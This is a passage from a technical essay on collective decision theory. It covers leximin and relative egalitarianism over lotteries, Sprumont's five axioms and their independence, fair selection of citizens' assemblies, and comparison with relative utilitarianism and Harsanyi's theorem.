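Lotteries that tie for first place under leximin must have the same utility vector, although sure options that tie can have different ones. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) proves that the optimum is unique in any closed, bounded convex set, such as the set of utility vectors of all lotteries over finitely many options. Suppose two lotteries with different utility vectors were both optimal. Among the people whose utilities differ between the vectors, let m be the lowest utility anyone has in either vector. A fair coin toss between the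 lotteries gives each of these people more than m, because each has at least m in both vectors and more than m in at least one. Everyone else's utility stays the same. Compared with a vector in which one of these people has m, the coin toss leaves fewer people at m and nobody new at or below it. Leximin therefore ranks the coin toss higher, which contradicts the assumption that both vectors were optimal.

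The best lottery need not be unique. If we added a fifth option that gives everybody 0.5, then that option, a coin flip between p and q, and any mixture of the two would produce the same vector, but only the new option would remove the risk that A or B ends up with 0.

Sprumont also describes a rule that breaks maximin ties by the sum of normalized utilities instead of by leximin. It meets all his axioms except Separability and needs only two linear programs, one to find t and one to maximize the sum while everybody keeps at least t. Both rules pick r in the variant, but leximin ranks (0.3, 0.5, 0.6) above (0.3, 0.4, 0.9), while the sum rule reverses that order.

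### When people only approve or disapprove

Normalized utilities are much easier to obtain if each person divides the options into good and bad and is indifferent within each group, because nobody has to answer questions about gambles. Good options then have utility 1 and bad ones 0, so a person's utility for a lottery is the probability that it selects an option they approve of. *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2005) treats this probability as the canonical measure of utility.

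Leximin guarantees each of n people a utility of at least 1/n in this setting. Drawing a person at random and choosing an option they like would already give everyone at least that much, and the leximin lottery's lowest utility is at least as high as any other lottery's. The same argument works for normalized utilities in general, with each person's best option in place of an approved one. However, Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that no rule can provide this guarantee, be efficient, and never give anyone a reason to misreport their preferences. Choosing at random among the options with the most approvals, which maximizes the sum of utilities, meets the other two conditions but can leave a minority with nothing.

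*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives a small example of how people can cheat. Person 1 approves of a and b, person 2 of b only, and person 3 of c only. Leximin selects b or c with equal probability, which gives everyone a utility of 1/2. If person 1 claims to approve of a only, the reported approvals no longer overlap, so each option gets probability 1/3. Person 1 still likes both a and b, so their true utility rises to 2/3, while the others' utility falls to 1/3.

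Aziz and colleagues prove that people no longer gain from such lies if the planner can exclude them from options they claim to dislike. If the options are times for a club meeting, the club can turn away members who said they couldn't attend. Person 1 would then be excluded whenever the lottery picked b, and would get only 1/3. The planner can't do this when the decision affects everyone, as with the site of a waste plant.

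Leximin also ignores the size of groups. If nine people approve only of a and one approves only of b, leximin chooses each option with probability one half. This is because a second person with the same utilities as A only repeats a constraint already in the linear programs. Someone with the same preferences as another voter can therefore abstain without affecting the result. Aziz and colleagues find this acceptable when a club has to give all its members some important training, but not when a city divides its budget among projects. They also study a rule that maximizes the product of utilities, which chooses a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1 in the nine-to-one case.

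### Selecting citizens' assemblies

The best-documented use of leximin over lotteries is in an approval problem of this kind, selecting the members of a citizens' assembly. An assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who meet to discuss a policy question. Organizers invite thousands of people and draw the panel from those who volunteer, subject to quotas for characteristics such as gender, age and education. Some groups, like college graduates, tend to volunteer more often than others, so members of underrepresented groups need a higher chance of selection for the panel to meet its quotas.

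Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, treat panel selection as a choice among lotteries over panels. Their LEXIMIN algorithm applies leximin to volunteers' selection probabilities. In the terms used here, the acceptable options are the panels that meet the quotas, and each volunteer approves of the panels that include them. If every volunteer appears on some acceptable panels but not others, the selection probabilities are normalized utilities. Relative utilitarianism would rank all these lotteries equally, because every panel has the same number of seats, so the probabilities always have the same sum.

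There are far too many possible panels to list, but an optimal lottery needs at most n + 1 of them, because by a theorem of Carathéodory that many options can produce any vector of n expected utilities. Flanigan and colleagues start with a small collection of panels and find the fairest lottery over it. They then search for the panel that looks likely to improve the lottery most, add it to the collection, and solve again. They stop when the search returns a panel already in the collection. This search is hard in theory, but integer programming software can do it in practice.

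They compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the algorithm the Sortition Foundation in the UK previously used, on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4 percent. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 percent, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6 percent. Computing the LEXIMIN lottery took 67 minutes on ordinary hardware. The improvement was smallest for a pool of 70 people and 24 places with loose quotas, where the lowest chance rose from at most 14.9 percent to 20 percent.

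Many volunteers had a better chance of selection under LEXIMIN. In the median assembly, 46 percent had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation alone had used the algorithm to select more than 40 panels. Leximin suits this setting unusually well because it is reasonable to assume that volunteers want a place and that their places are equally valuable, and nobody has to report a utility.

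### When there are too many options to list

Other problems have the same structure. The options may be all the ways of dividing a set of items, all the affordable combinations of public projects, or all the policies that a computer system could follow. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a planner can find the leximin lottery efficiently in any such problem, given a procedure that accepts any non-negative weight for each person and returns an option with the highest weighted sum of utilities.

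Their programs differ slightly from those above. Instead of fixing particular people, round k maximizes the sum of the k lowest utilities without reducing the sums achieved in earlier rounds. This expression is not linear as it stands, because who counts among the k lowest depends on the lottery. But the sum of the k lowest utilities equals the highest value of

k·y − Σ_i max(0, y − u_i)

over all numbers y, and linear constraints can express that. With utilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and k = 2, the highest value occurs at y = 0.6 and is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is indeed 0.2 + 0.6.

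Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with the same optimal value, in which each variable corresponds to a constraint of the original and each constraint to a variable. The original programs have few constraints but one variable per option, so their duals have few variables but one constraint per option. Checking all those constraints one by one would take too long, but they all hold unless some option's weighted sum of utilities exceeds 1, which the procedure for weighted sums can determine in one step. Hartman and colleagues repeat this check with different weights, and the options it finds are enough to build the lottery.

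This makes some lotteries easier to find than the best sure option. Suppose a planner divides indivisible items among people whose value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items. Maximizing a weighted sum is simple, because each item goes to the person with the highest weighted value for it. The planner can therefore find the leximin lottery in polynomial time. Finding the single division with the highest minimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most researchers doubt that one exists. If getting nothing is worth 0, normalizing means dividing each person's values by their value for the whole set of items, which only changes the weights.

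The theorem requires utilities that are never negative and an option that gives everybody 0. Normalized utilities are never negative. If no acceptable option is worst for everyone, a planner can add a fictitious one for the calculation. This changes nobody's endpoints, and the planner can remove the option afterwards by scaling up the other probabilities, which makes nobody worse off.

If the procedure for maximizing weighted sums is only approximate, the leximin lottery is approximate by the same factor. For instance, when people value additional items less the more they already have, a known procedure always achieves at least half the highest weighted sum, and a randomized one achieves about 63 percent with high probability. Improving on 63 percent is NP-hard.

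The factor guarantees less than it may appear to. Hartman and colleagues call a lottery a 0.9-approximation if leximin ranks its vector at least as high as 0.9 times the vector of every other lottery. A lottery can satisfy this through its lowest entry alone. In the variant of the example, the best vector is (0.5, 0.5, 1), and 0.99 times that is (0.495, 0.495, 0.99). The coin's vector of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) ranks higher because 0.5 exceeds 0.495. So the coin is a 0.99-approximation of r even though it gives C half as much as r does.

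A stricter definition requires every entry of the sorted vector to be within the factor, and the coin then achieves only 0.5. Hartman and colleagues point out that if the best vector is (10, 10, 100), then (9, 9, 90) counts as a 0.9-approximation under this definition but (9, 50, 50) does not, even though leximin ranks it higher. Under their own definition, any vector that ranks above a 0.9-approximation is also a 0.9-approximation, and the same holds for other factors. A planner who cares about people other than the worst off should still look at the whole vector rather than rely on the factor.

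### Small errors in the utilities

Leximin is discontinuous, so a very small change in one person's utilities can greatly affect someone else. In the variant where r gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), suppose A's utility for r is 0.49 instead of 0.5. The utilities of A and B then add up to at most 1 − 0.01x_r, so both can have 0.5 only if r has probability 0. The best lottery is the coin, and C's utility falls from 1 to 0.5. An error of the same size in the other direction does little harm. If A's utility for r is 0.51, the best lottery has a 99 percent chance of r and a 1 percent chance of q, and C still has 0.995.

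The lowest utility is 0.5 or very close to it in all three cases. Only C's outcome jumps, even though C's preferences haven't changed and C was never the worst off. Few people could say reliably whether they would accept a 49 or a 50 percent chance of their best option in place of r, but here C's result depends on A's answer.

Rounding in the software can have a similar effect but is easier to fix. With A's utility for r at 0.49, software that accepts any value of t within 0.005 of the maximum could return a lottery with a 99 percent chance of r. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the chance of r could be at most 2 percent, and C's expected utility at most 0.51. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a small enough tolerance guarantees a result as close as desired to the true optimum if the set of utility vectors is a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners), as it always is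 for lotteries over finitely many options. For some curved sets, no positive tolerance is small enough. The theorem concerns errors in solving the programs, and more precise software does not correct errors in the utilities.

The planner can avoid the jump with a smoother criterion, minimizing Σ_i exp(−c · u_i) instead of solving a sequence of programs. Low utilities dominate this sum more as the constant c grows. Abernethy and colleagues show that for lotteries over finitely many options, the result approaches the leximin optimum as c increases. The two lowest utilities converge quickly, but the others can converge much more slowly. With A's utility for r at 0.49 and c = 20, the best lottery gives r a probability of about 39 percent. A and B then have about 0.498 each and C about 0.69. C's utility still depends on A's answer, but it changes gradually. This lottery is not the leximin optimum,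 since it gives A and B slightly less than leximin would and C much more.

Treating nearly equal utilities as ties is not a reliable remedy either, because it can create a cycle like the one that majority voting produces. If options x, y and z have sorted utilities of (0.50, 0.6), (0.485, 0.7) and (0.47, 0.8), and differences of up to 0.02 in the lowest entry count as ties, then y ranks above x and z ranks above y, both on the second entry. But x ranks above z, because their lowest entries differ by 0.03. It is safer to keep leximin exact and solve the programs several times, moving each person's answers up and down by their likely error. If C's utility swings between 0.5 and 1, the planner knows that the recommendation depends on a difference nobody can measure.

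## Checking the rule against its axioms

Relative egalitarianism combines a 0-to-1 scale with leximin. Sprumont derives both from five axioms, conditions on how society's ranking may depend on people's preferences. Anyone who wants to reject the rule because of its results therefore has to reject at least one of the axioms.

### The framework and the five axioms

The framework assumes an infinite set of conceivable options, and each decision involves a finite subset of acceptable ones. Everyone has vNM preferences over the lotteries on that subset, and any combination of such preferences can occur. Society's ranking of those lotteries must be complete and transitive, but it need not meet the vNM conditions. Dhillon and Mertens imposed those conditions on society's ranking too, which left them far fewer rules to choose from.

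The proof assumes that any combination of preferences can occur, because it repeatedly constructs options with whatever utilities it needs. Many real decisions allow only some combinations. When people divide private goods, for example, economists often assume that each person cares only about their own share. Sprumont believes that the theorem has a counterpart in such settings but says that finding it isn't straightforward.

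By the theorem, relative egalitarianism is the only rule that meets the following five axioms. In the examples, Ann and Ben again have normalized utilities of (1, 0) for a and (0, 1) for b.

**Pareto Principle.** If everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does society. If someone also strictly prefers x, society strictly prefers it. An option that gives Ann and Ben (0.5, 0.6) must therefore rank above one that gives them (0.5, 0.5).

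**Anonymity.** If people exchange preferences, society's ranking stays the same. A planner can't favour a because Ann is the one who wants it.

**Preference for Compromise** applies when everyone has a strict preference between x and y, people disagree about which is better, and everyone finds z strictly better than the one they like less and no better than the one they like more. Society must then rank z at least as high as whichever of x and y it ranks lower. For example, if c gives Ann and Ben (0.7, 0.4), it is a compromise between a and b, so if society ranks a and b equally, it must rank c at least as high as both.

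**Independence of Inessential Expansions.** Adding options that change nobody's best or worst outcome leaves the ranking of the existing options unchanged. Option c lies within both people's ranges, so adding it can't affect how society ranks the lotteries between a and b. Adding an option that Ann likes less than b could change that ranking.

**Separability** requires that people who are indifferent between two options not affect how society ranks them. Suppose Lee joins Ann and Ben and is indifferent between a and b. If Lee's opinion of a third option changes, Lee's normalized utility for both might rise from 0.2 to 0.9, but society must still rank a and b as before.

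Relative egalitarianism meets these axioms. Raising one entry of a vector without lowering any other improves its leximin rank, which gives the Pareto Principle. Leximin sorts the entries before comparing vectors, so it ignores who has which. An inessential expansion doesn't change anyone's normalized utilities, and an entry that two vectors share doesn't affect how leximin compares them.

For Preference for Compromise, suppose leximin ranks x at least as high as y, so that y's lowest entry is no higher than x's. The person who does worst under z gets more from z than from whichever of x and y is worse for them, and neither x nor y gives anyone less than y's lowest entry. The lowest entry of z is therefore higher than that of y, so z ranks strictly above y. The axiom only requires z to rank at least as high as y. Sprumont thinks the strict version is desirable too, but he doesn't need to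 assume it because it follows from the five axioms.

### Why only normalized utilities matter

Deriving the rule from the axioms is harder than checking that the rule satisfies them. The first part of the proof uses only Independence of Inessential Expansions and Pareto Indifference, a weak part of the Pareto Principle under which society is indifferent between two options if everyone is.

These two conditions imply neutrality, meaning that the names of the options don't matter. Suppose society ranks a above b. Add a copy of every acceptable option, with everyone indifferent between each option and its copy. This is an inessential expansion because it changes nobody's best or worst outcome, so a still ranks above b. By Pareto Indifference, each copy ranks equal to its original, so the copy of a ranks above the copy of b. Now suppose instead that only the copies are acceptable at first. Adding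 the originals is also an inessential expansion, so the copy of a must already rank above the copy of b before the originals are added.

A similar construction shows that society's ranking can depend only on normalized utilities. Suppose Ann and Ben face two unrelated decisions, one about the site of a waste plant and the other about a library's opening hours. In each decision, one option gives them normalized utilities of (0.3, 0.8) and another gives them (0.6, 0.5). Society cannot rank the first option higher for the waste plant and the second higher for the library.

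We can see that it couldn't by combining the options from both decisions into a third. Ann and Ben each consider their best site exactly as good as their best opening hours, and their worst site exactly as bad as their worst hours. The combined decision is therefore an inessential expansion of each original, so both rankings carry over. Everyone is indifferent between the site and the hours that give (0.3, 0.8), and likewise for (0.6, 0.5), so by Pareto Indifference society is too. Society would then rank (0.3, 0.8) both above and below (0.6, 0.5), which transitivity rules out.

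The 0-to-1 scale enters the proof here, although none of the axioms mentions utility. Combining the two decisions works only if each person's best outcomes are equally good in both and their worst are equally bad. Otherwise, combining them would change somebody's range, and the independence axiom would not apply.

The argument doesn't cover somebody who is indifferent between all the sites but cares about the library, because we can't match them across the two decisions in this way. The two conditions would therefore permit a rule that uses leximin when everyone has something at stake and adds up normalized utilities otherwise. Separability excludes such rules. If Lee is indifferent between all the options, we can replace Lee with someone who likes a and b equally and dislikes a third option. Neither version of Lee has a preference between a and b, so society must rank a and b the same way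 in both cases.

### From compromise to leximin

The rest of the proof compares vectors of normalized utilities. In these terms, Preference for Compromise applies to any two vectors that differ for every person. If a third vector gives everyone more than the smaller of their two entries, it must rank at least as high as one of the two. (If it also gives someone more than the larger of their two entries, the Pareto Principle only strengthens its position.)

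Suppose we want to show that (0.3, 0.3) ranks above (0.2, 0.9):

1. Raise the second vector slightly, to (0.25, 0.95), and take its mirror image, (0.95, 0.25). The smaller entry is 0.25 for each person.
2. Since 0.3 is more than 0.25, (0.3, 0.3) ranks at least as high as one of these two vectors.
3. By Anonymity, the two vectors tie, so (0.3, 0.3) ranks at least as high as both.
4. By the Pareto Principle, (0.25, 0.95) ranks strictly above (0.2, 0.9). So (0.3, 0.3) does too.

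Nothing in the argument depends on the size of the second person's loss, which is why it leads to maximin.

With three people, the same reasoning takes more steps. Comparing (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) with (0.2, 0.8, 0.9) uses the second vector's two rotations, (0.9, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9, 0.2), and an intermediate vector, (0.25, 0.25, 0.85). Position by position, the smaller entries of the intermediate vector and the last rotation are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, so (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) must rank at least as high as one of those two. The intermediate vector, in turn, must rank at least as high as (0.2, 0.8, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.2, 0.8), whose smaller entries are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. In either case, (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) ranks at least as high as (0.2, 0.8, 0.9) or one of its rotations, and by Anonymity all three tie. Anything that improves on (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), even slightly, therefore ranks strictly above (0.2, 0.8, 0.9). Sprumont's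 general proof uses every reordering of the vector and adds a different small amount to each, so that no two give anybody the same utility.

Adding these amounts works only if no entry is already 1, because normalized utilities can't exceed 1. The published proof doesn't deal separately with vectors that contain a 1, but the gap can be filled. With two people, we can lower the other vector instead. For example, to show that (0.3, 0.3) ranks above (0.2, 1), we can lower (0.3, 0.3) to (0.25, 0.25). This still gives each person more than 0.2, their minimum across (0.2, 1) and (1, 0.2). So (0.25, 0.25) ranks at least as high as both of those vectors, and (0.3, 0.3) ranks strictly above (0.25, 0.25).

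With more people, an extra comparison is necessary, for example to show that (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) ranks above (0, 1, 1). The argument for entries below 1 already shows that (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) ranks above (0.02, 0.05, 0.05). But (0.02, 0.05, 0.05) gives each person more than the smaller of their entries in (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) and (0, 1, 1), so it must rank at least as high as one of those two. Since it ranks below (0.04, 0.04, 0.04), it must rank at least as high as (0, 1, 1). By the Pareto Principle, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) ranks strictly above (0.02, 0.05, 0.05), and therefore above (0, 1, 1).

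Separability then extends maximin to leximin. Compare (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) with (0.2, 0.4, 0.9). The lowest entries are equal, so maximin doesn't rank either vector above the other. The first person is indifferent between the two, so Separability lets us change that person's utility from 0.2 to 0.9 in both without affecting society's ranking. The vectors become (0.9, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.4, 0.9). The first now has the higher minimum, so the first of the original vectors must also rank higher. If different people have the lowest utility in the two vectors, Anonymity lets us reorder the entries first.

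This proof relies on Separability more than it has to. With two people, Separability follows from the Pareto Principle, because if one person is indifferent, the other's preference decides. With three or more, a longer proof in the 2009 version of the paper shows that the other four axioms imply maximin, meaning that society strictly prefers an option with a higher minimum. According to Sprumont, Separability serves only to strengthen maximin to leximin, and a weaker condition would be enough. Under that condition, if society strictly prefers a to b when Lee is indifferent between all options, it still does when Lee has other preferences but remains indifferent between a and b.

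### Rules that fail only one axiom

No axiom follows from the other four. Sprumont shows this by giving, for each one, a rule that violates it and meets the rest.

If we drop the Pareto Principle, the other axioms allow society to rank all options equally, which is enough to show that the principle is indispensable. Sprumont offers a second example, which applies leximin to 1 minus each normalized utility and so tends to favour what people dislike, but this rule also seems to violate Preference for Compromise. Suppose c gives Ann and Ben (1, 0.5), so that Ann likes it as much as a and Ben places it halfway between a and b. Subtracting from 1 and sorting gives (0, 1) for both a and b and (0, 0.5) for c, so the rule ranks the compromise c below both a and b.

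Without Anonymity, society could adopt Ann's ranking, consult Ben only where she is indifferent, and so on down a fixed list of people. This serial dictatorship trivially respects compromises, since Ann prefers any compromise to the worse of her two options.

Relative utilitarianism violates only Preference for Compromise. An option that gives (0.1, 0.1) is a compromise between a and b, but its total is 0.2, while a and b each total 1.

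The rule from the previous section that breaks maximin ties by the sum violates only Separability. It ranks (0.3, 0.4, 0.9) above (0.3, 0.5, 0.6). If the first person's utility changes to 0.9 in both, the minimums become 0.4 and 0.5, and the ranking reverses, although the first person has no preference between the two. Endriss shows that plain maximin has a similar flaw. It ranks (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) equally, but if the first person gets 10 more in both, maximin ranks the first vector higher.

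The examples for Independence of Inessential Expansions are more instructive because they replace the scale and keep leximin. One of them measures a person's utility for a lottery by the share of all acceptable lotteries that are no better for that person. With only two options, this equals normalized utility, since a lottery with a 60 percent chance of a person's favourite is at least as good for them as 60 percent of the lotteries. With three options, the lotteries form a triangle, and the share is a fraction of its area. If the middle option has normalized utility m, a lottery with normalized utility t has a share of t²/m when t is at most m, and 1 − (1 − t)²/(1 − m) when t is higher.

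The table shows how leximin ranks two lotteries between a and b when it uses these shares. In every row, normalized utilities would be (0.5, 0.5) for the coin and (0.6, 0.4) for the other lottery, so relative egalitarianism ranks the coin higher.

| Acceptable options | Fair coin between a and b | 60 percent a, 40 percent b | Higher by leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.40) | Coin |
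| a, b and c, where c gives (0.7, 0.4) | (0.36, 0.58) | (0.51, 0.40) | 60–40 lottery |
| a listed twice, b | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.36, 0.64) | 60–40 lottery |

Adding c reverses the ranking without changing anyone's best or worst outcome, which violates the axiom. The rule meets the other four because each person's share depends only on that person's preferences and rises whenever they get something they prefer.

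Another of Sprumont's rules in effect squares the normalized utilities of anyone who sorts the sure options into at most two levels, and leaves everyone else's unchanged. When a and b are the only options, the rule squares both people's utilities, which doesn't change their order, so the coin ranks first. Suppose c then becomes acceptable, and Ann places it at 0.7 while Ben likes it exactly as much as b. The rule now squares only Ben's utilities. The coin gives (0.5, 0.25), and a lottery with a 40 percent chance of a and a 60 percent chance of b gives (0.4, 0.36), so the lottery ranks above the coin.

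These rules can arise because the framework doesn't require society to have vNM preferences. If it did, a planner couldn't add up shares or squares, since the totals generally wouldn't produce vNM preferences. Without that requirement, society can value a coin toss, but it is harder to justify one particular scale.

### Would a weaker independence axiom be enough?

The last row of the table shows a more serious defect in the share measure. Listing a twice, perhaps under two names, changes the ranking of lotteries between a and b. The best lottery changes from a fair coin toss to a 71 percent chance of a, so Ann gains by having her favourite entered twice, which hardly anyone would accept as fair.

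Independence of Redundant Alternatives rules out this kind of manipulation but requires much less than Independence of Inessential Expansions. An option is redundant if there is a single lottery over the existing options that everyone finds exactly as good as that option. The axiom requires that adding redundant options not change the ranking of the old ones. A copy of option a is redundant, but an option that gives Ann utility 1 and Ben utility 0.5 is not, because no lottery between a and b gives both of them these utilities. This option is not redundant even though adding it leaves their best and worst outcomes unchanged.

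Both the share measure and the squaring rule violate this weaker axiom, but Sprumont shows that for two people it isn't sufficient to single out relative egalitarianism. His counterexample is a rule that first finds the lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's normalized utilities. It then raises each person's normalized utilities to the power of that person's utility under the lottery, and ranks the results by leximin. Redundant options don't affect the rule because they add no new combinations of utilities.

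With only a and b, the coin maximizes the product, so both exponents are 0.5. Raising everyone's utilities to the same power doesn't affect leximin, and the coin ranks first. Adding c, which gives (1, 0.5), changes Ann's exponent to 1 and leaves Ben's at 0.5, because c now maximizes the product. The 60–40 lottery then gives about (0.6, 0.63) and ranks above the coin, which gives about (0.5, 0.71). Adding c changed the ranking even though c is within everyone's range, but c wasn't redundant.

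This counterexample doesn't work for three people because it then violates Separability. Suppose Lee joins Ann and Ben and is indifferent between a, b and c. Ann's and Ben's exponents remain 1 and 0.5, so the 60–40 lottery still ranks above the coin. If Lee then comes to dislike c but stays indifferent between a and b, any probability of c lowers Lee's utility. The coin between a and b now maximizes the product, Ann and Ben both have an exponent of 0.5, and the coin ranks above the 60–40 lottery, even though Lee is indifferent between these two lotteries throughout.

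So for three or more people, Independence of Redundant Alternatives might be enough when combined with the other axioms. Sprumont called the question interesting but seemingly difficult, and it still appears to be open. The closest later result, by Peitler and Schlag, concerns the sum of normalized utilities. They use an axiom they call "quite close" to Independence of Inessential Expansions. It applies to options that each person finds equivalent to some lottery over the others, and the lottery can differ between people. They prove that if the axiom covered only redundant options, for which the same lottery must work for everyone, rules other than the sum would also satisfy their axioms. But they don't assume Separability, which rules out the counterexample for three people, so their result doesn't settle the question for leximin.

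### How much rests on convenience

The answer would matter because the case for the stronger axiom is weak. Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason to ignore an option in the middle of everyone's range when ranking the others. His main justification is that a rule that meets the axiom is relatively simple to use, because only fairly radical changes to the acceptable set affect the ranking. He also calls the focus on best and worst outcomes "somewhat ad hoc", though natural and hard to avoid. Klaus Nehring used a similar condition in 2000 to study how one person should choose when they know nothing about which state of the world will occur.

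This axiom determines who counts as worst off. The other axioms give priority to whoever has the lowest number but leave open how to calculate the numbers. If we measured Ann's and Ben's utilities by shares in the three-option case, a coin flip between a and b would leave Ann worse off than Ben, at 0.36 against 0.58. On the 0-to-1 scale, they are equal. The argument for treating them as equal rests largely on simplicity, which is a better reason for adopting a voting procedure or a tax form than for deciding who is worst off.

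Sprumont's own argument that a new option can turn b into a compromise adds to the difficulty. In his example, the new option changes people's best and worst outcomes. But a middling option might also seem a better compromise when most alternatives are much worse for somebody, even if those extremes stay the same. The axiom excludes this view without an argument against it.

Independence of Inessential Expansions still has some practical value for a planner. It lets the council choosing a site for a waste plant add a dozen middling sites to its list without reconsidering how the original ones compare. Under the share measure, the council would have to recalculate everyone's utilities for every lottery each time it added sites. The axiom also prevents one kind of manipulation, since nobody can change the ranking of two sites by proposing a third that lies within everyone's range. People can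 still change the ranking by proposing extreme options, as Maya and Tom did.

### How strong Preference for Compromise is

Preference for Compromise, the other central axiom, has a clearer ethical motivation but requires more than that motivation supports. It extends Diamond and Sen's point about lotteries to any option that everyone ranks between a and b, however poor it is. Anonymity and neutrality require a and b to tie, so an option that gives (0.1, 0.1) must rank at least as high as both, and above both under the strict version of the axiom. The same is true of an option that gives (0.001, 0.001). Sprumont acknowledges that moving to such a compromise can help its supporters far less than it hurts its opponents, and he calls the axiom very powerful.

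One can accept Diamond and Sen's point without going this far. Suppose society adds up the square roots of people's normalized utilities. Options a and b each score 1 and the coin toss scores about 1.41, so society strictly prefers the toss. But (0.1, 0.1) scores about 0.63 and ranks below a and b. An equal compromise has to give each person more than 0.25 to rank above them. This rule satisfies all of Sprumont's axioms except Preference for Compromise, for any number of people. The concern about lotteries therefore doesn't lead to leximin without the further judgment that avoiding the worse of two outcomes matters more than any gain to someone else.

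Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion in a setting where people may disagree about probabilities. They call Preference for Compromise "complex" and replace it with conditions on mixing outcomes. Their weak condition requires society to rank a fair coin toss between two outcomes at least as high as one of them. Together with Independence of Inessential Expansions and several other axioms, this condition leads to a family of rules. Each rule has a set of weightings of the individuals and values an option at its lowest weighted sum of normalized utilities across that set. The rule is a weighted sum if the set contains only one weighting, and maximin if it contains every possible weighting, because the lowest sum then puts all the weight on the worst-off person.

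Kurata and Nakamura need a stronger condition to obtain maximin alone, one that requires society to value any hedge between two outcomes, not only a fair coin toss. They also use it to derive the relative leximin rule. Their conditions are easier to state than Sprumont's, but in both cases valuing a fair chance does not by itself imply giving the worst-off absolute priority.

A defender of Preference for Compromise can reply that nobody would choose (0.1, 0.1) if lotteries are available. Ann and Ben both prefer the coin, which gives them 0.5 each, so the poor compromise ranks above a and b but is never selected. The objection matters more when a planner can't randomize, for example because the law requires a reasoned decision. It also applies to larger groups even with lotteries, because the axioms together imply maximin. As the previous section showed, nine people who want option a get only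 an even chance of it if a tenth person wants b. This consequence is hard to see in advance because Preference for Compromise never directly compares nine large gains with one small loss. It leads to the result through a chain of intermediate options, none of which need be available.

### Objections to the familiar axioms

The Pareto Principle is usually the least controversial axiom, but it rules out giving any weight to equality after the coin toss. Suppose an option e gives Ann and Ben 0.5 each with certainty. Both are indifferent between e and the coin, so by Pareto Indifference society must be as well. But only e leaves them equal after the toss, which gives a planner who cares about that equality a reason to prefer it.

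Separability also has a drawback for egalitarians, because it prevents society from considering how people compare with those who have no stake in a choice. Suppose an option would raise Ben from 0.4 to 0.5, lower Ann from 0.9 to 0.6, and leave Lee unaffected. Someone might favour it if Lee is at 0.9, because Ben is then clearly behind everyone else, but oppose it if Lee is at 0.1, because Ben is then comparatively well off. Separability requires the same answer in both cases, and leximin favours the option in both.

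## Choosing between leximin and the sum of normalized utilities

Relative utilitarianism meets all of Sprumont's axioms except Preference for Compromise. It uses the same 0-to-1 scale as relative egalitarianism, so doubts about the scale count against both rules. The rules differ in how a planner combines the normalized utilities.

When there are only two options, a and b, and nobody is indifferent between them, everyone has a normalized utility of 1 for one and 0 for the other, so adding up utilities is the same as counting votes. For this reason, Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, treats the result as close to a generalization of Kenneth May's theorem on majority rule. If 999 people want a and one wants b, both rules rank a above b. Leximin does so because a leaves one person at 0 and b leaves 999 there. But leximin ranks a fair coin toss between them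 above both, as it did with nine people against one, whereas the sum ranks the coin toss below a, with a total of 500 against 999. The best-known argument for adding up utilities also concerns lotteries.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, mentioned earlier, says that if individuals and society all have vNM preferences and society follows the Pareto Principle, society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. In the version that Karni and Weymark use, society's utility for a lottery x is

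U(x) = w_1·u_1(x) + … + w_n·u_n(x) + c,

where all the weights are positive and the constant c doesn't affect the ranking. Once we have chosen the utility functions, the weights are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, so society's utility for a lottery can depend only on the vector of individual utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of their utilities for the two. Because society's preferences meet the vNM conditions, its utility for the coin toss is also the average of its utilities for the two lotteries. The same holds for uneven odds, with weighted averages. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, preserves averages in this way.

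Relative egalitarianism respects the Pareto Principle but is not a weighted sum, so it must violate one of the vNM conditions. The important one is the independence axiom. If society ranks x at least as high as y, the axiom requires it to rank a lottery between x and z at least as high as a lottery between y and z with the same odds.

In the earlier example of Ann and Ben, leximin ranks a and b equally. By the independence axiom, a half chance of a and a half chance of b must then tie with a half chance of b and another half chance of b, which is simply b. But leximin ranks the coin strictly above b. (Leximin also violates the vNM condition of continuity. Maximin doesn't, yet it fails the independence axiom in the same way.)

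In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) writes that Harsanyi's result can be seen as an impossibility theorem for egalitarians, because nobody can accept its assumptions and also give even slight priority to equality in vNM utilities. Relative egalitarianism keeps the Pareto Principle and gives up the independence axiom for society.

### From a weighted sum to an equal one

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights on individual utilities. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the weights could depend on everyone's preferences. A planner could give almost no weight to people whose tastes the planner considers bad, or extra weight to someone whose preferences are unlike everybody else's in order to protect minorities. Relative utilitarianism permits neither, so deriving it requires further axioms.

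Dhillon and Mertens require society to have vNM preferences and treat people anonymously. They add Independence of Redundant Alternatives, the weaker independence axiom from the previous section. They also assume a very weak form of monotonicity (roughly, that support for an option can't count against it) and continuity, which limits how abruptly the social ranking can change when preferences do. According to Börgers and Choo, without continuity the other axioms would allow a person's weight to depend on how many people share their preferences.

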